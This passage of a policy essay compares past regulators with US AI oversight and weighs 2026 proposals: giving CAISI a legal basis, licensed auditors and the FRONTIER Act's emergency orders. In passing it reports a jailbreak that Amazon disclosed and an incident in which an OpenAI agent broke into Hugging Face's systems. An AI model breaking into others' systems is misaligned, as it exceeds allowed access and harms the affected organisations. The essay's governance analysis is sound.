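| AEC, 1947–1975 | Partly | Partly: more open after 1957 | Partly: it allowed construction before settling safety questions | Partly | Weak |
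| NRC, 1975–2024 | Partly: it underrated small failures before 1979 | Yes | Partly: safe but often slow | Yes, with inspectors at each plant | Yes, after 1979 |
| FAA and NTSB, since 1958 | Mostly: the 737 MAX was a serious failure | Yes | Mixed: late on the DC-10 and the 737 MAX | Yes | Mostly: they missed the pattern near Washington |
| NIH guidelines, since 1976 | Yes, after a period of guesswork | Yes | Yes, before any known harm | Partly: it relied on local committees | Yes |
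| Operation Warp Speed, 2020–2021 | Left to the FDA | Left to the FDA | Yes | Left to permanent agencies | Little: it closed after its task |

None of the cases matches AI closely, and the most obvious difference is speed. A nuclear plant takes years to build, so the NRC can raise questions during construction. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012 and got approval in 2017, and a frontier lab may release several generations of models in that time. Genetic engineering moved faster, but NIH still had two and a half years between its first guidelines and their first major revision. Warp Speed moved at roughly the pace of AI, but it had the help of the FDA, which had been judging medicines for decades.

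AI's private ownership also weakens the comparison with nuclear power and genetic engineering. The AEC owned the fuel and many of the laboratories, and NIH paid for most of the relevant research, so both knew much about the work they regulated. Warp Speed was a large, well-funded customer of the vaccine makers. Aviation is closer to AI because private companies design the planes and know more about them than the FAA does. But the FAA must certify an airliner's design before the plane can legally carry passengers, and no general law requires similar approval for an AI model.

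AI models are much easier to copy than reactors or airliners. The FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the country because airlines knew where the planes were. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from use after thousands of people have downloaded it. Recombinant DNA is a better match, since its methods spread quickly through published papers, but a user still needed a laboratory and some skill. Vaccines are hard to copy, and Operation Warp Speed had no reason to stop people from copying them.

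Finally, the risks from AI are harder to measure. Aviation investigators can learn from thousands of near misses and from the wreckage of crashes. Nuclear engineers had less experience with severe accidents, but they could study how each part of a reactor might fail. The scientists at Asilomar faced the most similar uncertainty, and experiments with a standard strain of bacteria settled much of it within a few years. AI testers have no equivalent of that strain, because each new model can have abilities that the last one lacked.

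## Can law and planning make oversight depend less on who governs?

Institutional planning means deciding before a crisis who will act, what evidence they need and which powers they can use. For a jailbreak like the one Amazon reported in June 2026, a plan might name the commerce secretary as the decision-maker, require a comparison with rival models before any decision, and guarantee the company written reasons. A White House could write such a plan in a few weeks, but getting the next White House to use it would be much harder.

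### Plans that a new team set aside

President Eisenhower gave the National Security Council (NSC) an unusually thorough planning system. Its Planning Board, made up of senior officials from the main departments, met two or three times a week to draft policy papers. When departments disagreed, the board set out their rival positions so that Eisenhower could choose between them. The Operations Coordinating Board checked whether agencies carried out the decisions. Eisenhower chaired 329 of the council's 366 meetings in eight years.

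Critics in the Senate thought the system produced too much paper and too many weak compromises, and John F. Kennedy agreed. In February 1961, a month after taking office, he abolished the Operations Coordinating Board by executive order and let the Planning Board lapse. Two months later, the Bay of Pigs invasion by CIA-trained Cuban exiles failed disastrously. Fred Greenstein and Richard Immerman argue in *Effective National Security Advising* (2000) that later presidents could still learn from Eisenhower's methods. But the old system might not have stopped the invasion, because the CIA had begun planning it under Eisenhower, and a small secret group had overseen that work outside the Planning Board.

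In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the NSC staff wrote a different kind of plan, a 69-page playbook for dangerous outbreaks. It listed questions for officials to ask at each stage, such as whether health workers had enough protective equipment, and named the agencies that should act on the answers. In March 2020, the news site Politico reported that the Trump administration had not followed the playbook. Officials replied that newer plans had replaced it. The administration had kept planning for pandemics, and in 2019 the health department ran a flu pandemic exercise that exposed confusion over who was in charge.

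The White House had also reorganized its health-security staff in 2018, when National Security Adviser John Bolton merged their office into a larger one that dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Beth Cameron, who had led the office under President Obama, wrote in 2020 that closing it had contributed to the slow response to COVID-19. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged office, answered that the specialists had stayed and that the merger had removed overlapping jobs. Both accounts may be right, because the experts were still there but no senior official at the NSC worked only on epidemics.

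A plan is more likely to survive a change of administration if officials use it routinely as well as in emergencies. The playbook went unused between emergencies. An AI plan could avoid that if officials followed its steps in every model review, including the easy ones, because a new team would then inherit staff who already worked that way. Kennedy's case is less encouraging, since he dropped Eisenhower's system even though Eisenhower's staff had used it constantly.

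### Fixed responses to scored risks

The government already bases deadlines for fixing software security flaws on severity scores. In 2019, CISA ordered civilian agencies to fix critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30. Bailey wants a similar scale of responses for AI models, and he wants officials to settle in advance "who decides, on what evidence, with what notice, and with what recourse."

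On such a ladder, a developer might get a month to repair a weakness with a low score, have to limit the model to vetted customers for a middle score, and have to take it offline for the highest. In June, officials would have had to score the weakness both in Anthropic's models and in the older models still on sale that shared it. If they had still treated Anthropic's models more strictly, the scores would have shown the reason.

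The ladder would cost little to write, but the technical staff who produce the scores are expensive, and Bailey doubts the government has enough of them.

A score can also be a poor guide to danger. CISA found that attackers often exploit flaws with modest scores, so in 2021 it added a list of flaws that attackers were known to be using, usually with a two-week deadline for fixing new ones. A new AI model has no such record of attacks. Because AI companies proposed the draft scoring system, officials would also need to check that it doesn't favor their own models.

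### Building capacity before writing heavy rules

Governments are bad at predicting technology. Winter and Bullock (*Radical Optionality*, 2026) give the example of a 1992 law on home audio taping, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. But they point out that hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for clear proof of danger will start too late.

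Winter and Bullock propose building the government's capacity now and delaying heavy rules until the evidence supports them. The government would get strong institutions, better information about what the labs are doing, and flexible legal powers to use if a risk became intolerable. They think this would impose negligible burdens on companies. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and they say governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money and effort. They argue that if AI may change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even a measure with a 5% chance of helping is worth paying for.

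This argument is convincing for CAISI, where the sums under discussion are tiny by federal standards. It's less helpful for choosing between projects, because the people proposing almost any AI program could claim it has a 5% chance of helping.

People who favor strict licensing object to the delay, because a well-staffed government without binding rules may still act too late if dangerous models arrive suddenly. Winter and Bullock reply that sweeping restrictions have no realistic chance of passing soon, so these critics should support building government capacity in the meantime. A free-market critic could worry instead that an agency with money and unused powers will find reasons to use them.

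Capacity also needs to come with a procedure that makes officials look at the findings, which CAISI lacked in June.

### Putting CAISI in statute

Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a permanent legal basis. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill authorizes $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, about twice what Congress provided for 2026. If all of that went to technical staff, it would pay for 57 people at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 each.

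Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, then withdrew it. Transformer reports that a House rule keeps such bills below a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and that the ceiling was $20 million at the time. The bill also orders a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy Department, partly because NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, whose mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety.

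Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had gone further in a June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It authorizes the full $100 million a year, requires the White House to include CAISI's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and lets the director send findings directly to the National Security Council. The provisions on the director may be the draft's most useful ones for coordination, because CAISI had no guaranteed place in the June discussions. When companies voluntarily share information with CAISI, the draft also bars governments from using it to regulate the activity it describes, which could make companies more willing to share bad news.

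But giving the director a seat at the meeting wouldn't oblige anyone to take the director's advice. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, told Transformer that the smaller bill would let CAISI do roughly what it does now "a little bit better".

The draft's legal basis for CAISI would also expire three years after enactment, so a law passed in mid-2027 would lapse in mid-2030. This gives Congress a date to correct mistakes, but it weakens the commitment to companies. The testing facility in the earlier example costs 4 units and returns 1 unit for each year the policy lasts, so three certain years would return only 3 units, less than the facility costs.

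### Licensed outside auditors

The Accord lets AI companies decide what counts as an independent auditor. The draft Great American AI Act would give that decision to CAISI, which would license auditors and set rules on their methods and conflicts of interest. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year and undergo an audit every six months. The auditor could see unredacted records and would report to CAISI. If a new ability made an earlier approval invalid, the auditor would have to tell CAISI within seven days.

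CAISI would have to revoke an auditor's license if its methods became obsolete or if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, favors this approach because the law would set the goal and competing auditors could keep improving their tests. It's a good answer to the worry that Congress will write into law a benchmark that is useless a year later.

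The companies would pay for the audits, and CAISI could charge fees to both auditors and large developers. AI companies that pay their own auditors might look for lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

The threat of losing a license should discourage this, but only if CAISI can recognize a bad audit. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the draft gives licensed auditors immunity from claims over a catastrophe unless they commit willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. There is a reasonable case for some protection, since few firms would accept the risk of being sued for a billion-dollar disaster. But this immunity is so broad that it leaves the license as almost the only check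 on careless work.

Transformer also notes that the draft doesn't require companies to carry out their auditors' recommendations. A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, partly addresses this. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can then consider an emergency order.

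### A law that binds officials too

Dean Ball's proposal focuses more on limiting the government. In Hyperdimensional, he borrows a division of labor from legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Voters and politicians would decide how much catastrophic risk to accept, and competing private bodies, under public supervision, would work out how to meet that standard. A statute could also limit the reasons officials may give for blocking a model, as with new medicines.

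Ball's approach requires time and staff, because an agency that has to defend its decisions needs to keep careful records. It could also prevent officials from acting when they have strong suspicions but little proof.

The emergency powers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) are an attempt to handle this problem. They would work as follows:

1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That means, roughly, a serious risk of a single incident that kills or badly injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.
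2. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the secretary thinks there's no time, he has to explain why in writing.
3. A provisional order can then restrict the model for up to 45 days. It must say what would end the restriction and, if a repair is possible, what the company should do. Congress gets a copy within three days.
4. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to rule on it.
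5. A final order needs a full written explanation. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it if he makes a new finding on current facts.

Under these rules, Anthropic would have known on June 12 what it had to fix, and Congress would have seen the order by June 15. When Commerce lifted the order, it would have had to publish its reasons, though it could have removed sensitive details.

But the June restrictions lasted only 18 days, well within the 45-day provisional stage, when courts usually couldn't intervene. The secretary would issue the order and rule on the company's objection to it, although he could appoint someone else to run the hearing. Unless Congress also limited the use of export controls against models, Commerce could avoid the new procedure by sending another letter like June's.

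The act would bind officials much more when they regulate AI than when they use it. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so it wouldn't settle a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.

### The bills and the next Congress

None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main changes | Progress in 2026 |
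|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI in statute at $100 million a year, licensed auditors, limits on state laws | Released in June; the sponsors then pursued parts of it as separate bills |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI in statute at $20 million a year | Unanimous approval by the House Science Committee in June |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety reports, licensed auditors, emergency orders, limits on state laws | Introduced on July 23; still in committee in September |

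LegiScan's bill tracker, *US HB9925* (2026), gives the FRONTIER Act's committee status. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill with two more members from each party. One of them, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called it "not perfect" but wanted something that could "actually pass this Congress", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

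The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Their last chance before then is usually to attach the proposal to a bill that Congress has to pass. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the annual defense bill as one of the few such opportunities, and the version for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions.

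Democrats will control both houses from January after winning the November elections. To pass laws, they will still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Some Republicans are interested in AI safety. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reported that seven of the 26 founding members of a House AI safety caucus, launched on November 19, are Republicans. The founders cited the July incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems.

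Giving CAISI a legal basis probably has the best chance of passing because it's cheap, requires almost nothing from companies and cleared committee without opposition. Mandatory audits will be harder to pass. The Great American AI Act draft stalled partly because most Democrats thought it would block too many state laws, and a Democratic majority has less reason to accept that. But many Republicans and companies want a single national standard, so Democrats may have to accept a narrower limit on state laws to get federal audits.

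Bullock expects long lulls and then sudden action after an alarming event. If he's right, a bill that already has clear definitions and a tested procedure could be very useful, even if it fails to pass in 2027. Congress would otherwise have to write one in a hurry.

### How far a statute protects an agency

A president cannot abolish an office created by statute without Congress. He can still weaken it in several ways, most simply by replacing its leader.

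In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without accusing her of doing anything wrong. The FTC's statute lets a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935. Lower courts ordered her return. In September 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* to keep her out of office while it considered whether such limits are constitutional. In May 2025, it had let Trump remove members of two other independent agencies, while suggesting that the Federal Reserve is a special case.

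Supporters of this approach argue that voters choose the president, so they should be able to hold him responsible for everyone who carries out the law. They add that an AI regulator nobody could remove might make bad decisions for years. Opponents argue that Congress created these agencies, and presidents signed the laws, to keep some decisions away from day-to-day politics.

Congress would be unwise to rely on job protection to keep an AI agency independent. Trump's removal of a nuclear safety commissioner in June 2025 showed that a tradition of job protection does little to restrain a president who doesn't share it. The current AI bills don't attempt such protection. The Great American AI Act draft lets the commerce secretary choose CAISI's director, and the FRONTIER Act does the same for a new under secretary for AI security. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing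 office* criticizes the act for mentioning the under secretary's office, which would carry out most of its provisions, in only one line of the definitions.

Money is another weak point. A law that authorizes $100 million only permits Congress to provide that amount later. Even if Congress provides it, a president may try not to spend it. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president ask Congress to cancel funds and hold them for up to 45 days while it decides. In late August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel about $4.9 billion in foreign aid, so close to the end of the fiscal year that much of the money would expire before the 45 days were over. GAO, Congress's auditor, considers this tactic illegal, but the Supreme Court let the administration keep about $4 billion frozen while a lawsuit over the money continued.

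The Great American AI Act draft would make funding for AI oversight somewhat less dependent on who governs. Its funds would "remain available until expended", so an administration couldn't make them expire by delaying. CAISI could also spend its fees without waiting for Congress to approve them each year. Neither provision would help if the director, who answers to the commerce secretary, chose not to spend the money.

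An administration can also leave posts empty. After COVID-19, Congress tried to end the argument over the White House health-security staff by creating a pandemic preparedness office in a 2022 law. President Biden opened it in 2023. By mid-2025, under Trump, news reports described the office as nearly empty, though it still existed in law. The AI draft gives the commerce secretary three months to appoint CAISI's director but sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

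A statute protects oversight better when somebody outside the administration can act on it. An essay in Asterisk points to a proposed law for AI whistleblowers. Under it, an employee punished by her company for reporting a danger could complain to the Labor Department, then go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. An unfriendly department could delay her case but not block it. The essay also recommends reviving an expert office that advised Congress on technology from 1972 until lawmakers cut its funding in 1995. Such an office could question a president's claims about an AI model because it would work for Congress, not for him.

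The Great American AI Act draft lets state attorneys general sue companies that break its rules. But if the US attorney general sues over the same violation, the state's case must pause until the federal one ends. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and let it drag on. The audit rules have a similar gap, because companies can't hire licensed auditors if CAISI never licenses any.

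### What could go wrong with a stronger law

Congress could easily write an early mistake into law and make it hard to correct. Both House texts define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, much as Biden's 2023 order did. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. This makes sense if computing power becomes cheaper and ordinary models start to exceed the threshold. But if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, officials would need a new law to cover those models.

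The act's rules on safety frameworks also apply only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue over three years and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A lab that spent billions on a powerful model but sold nothing would be exempt, though the commerce secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. An expiry date limits the damage from such errors. Letting officials move a threshold in either direction, with notice and published reasons, would also limit it.

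In 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. The 2026 proposals are narrower. The Great American AI Act draft would stop states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models, but would still let them regulate how people use the models. The FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting but leave states free to protect consumers and children, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50.

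Companies have good reason to want one standard, since different audit rules in several states could cost a lot without making anyone safer. But state laws are a backup if a president doesn't enforce the federal one, so overriding them makes oversight depend more on who governs. The draft would also limit state laws at once, while giving companies up to a year to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. Congress could avoid this gap by overriding a state rule only after the federal version is working.

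The most serious risk is that a future president will misuse the new powers. An administration that can suspend any frontier model would be very tempted to do so in a political dispute with the model's developer. A company could lose its lead over competitors during a 45-day suspension, even if the secretary never managed to justify a final order. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described the case for letting the government shut down risky models after the July incident, but in another year the risk might come from the official who holds that power.

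Supporters can fairly answer that export controls already give the government such a power, as Anthropic found in June. Replacing that power with the FRONTIER Act's procedure would probably make abuse harder, but if the new power were added and the old one left untouched, a hostile president could use either.

The act has some safeguards. The secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and he has to show adequate evidence at a hearing. But he only has to consult the under secretary for AI security, whom he appoints, and can overrule the technical advice. Congress could require a second signature from outside the department, perhaps the NSA director's. That would make it harder for one official to act on a grudge, though a president could still pressure both. A court hearing within a week of the first order, in private if the evidence is classified, would be a stronger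 check because the president can't fire the judge.
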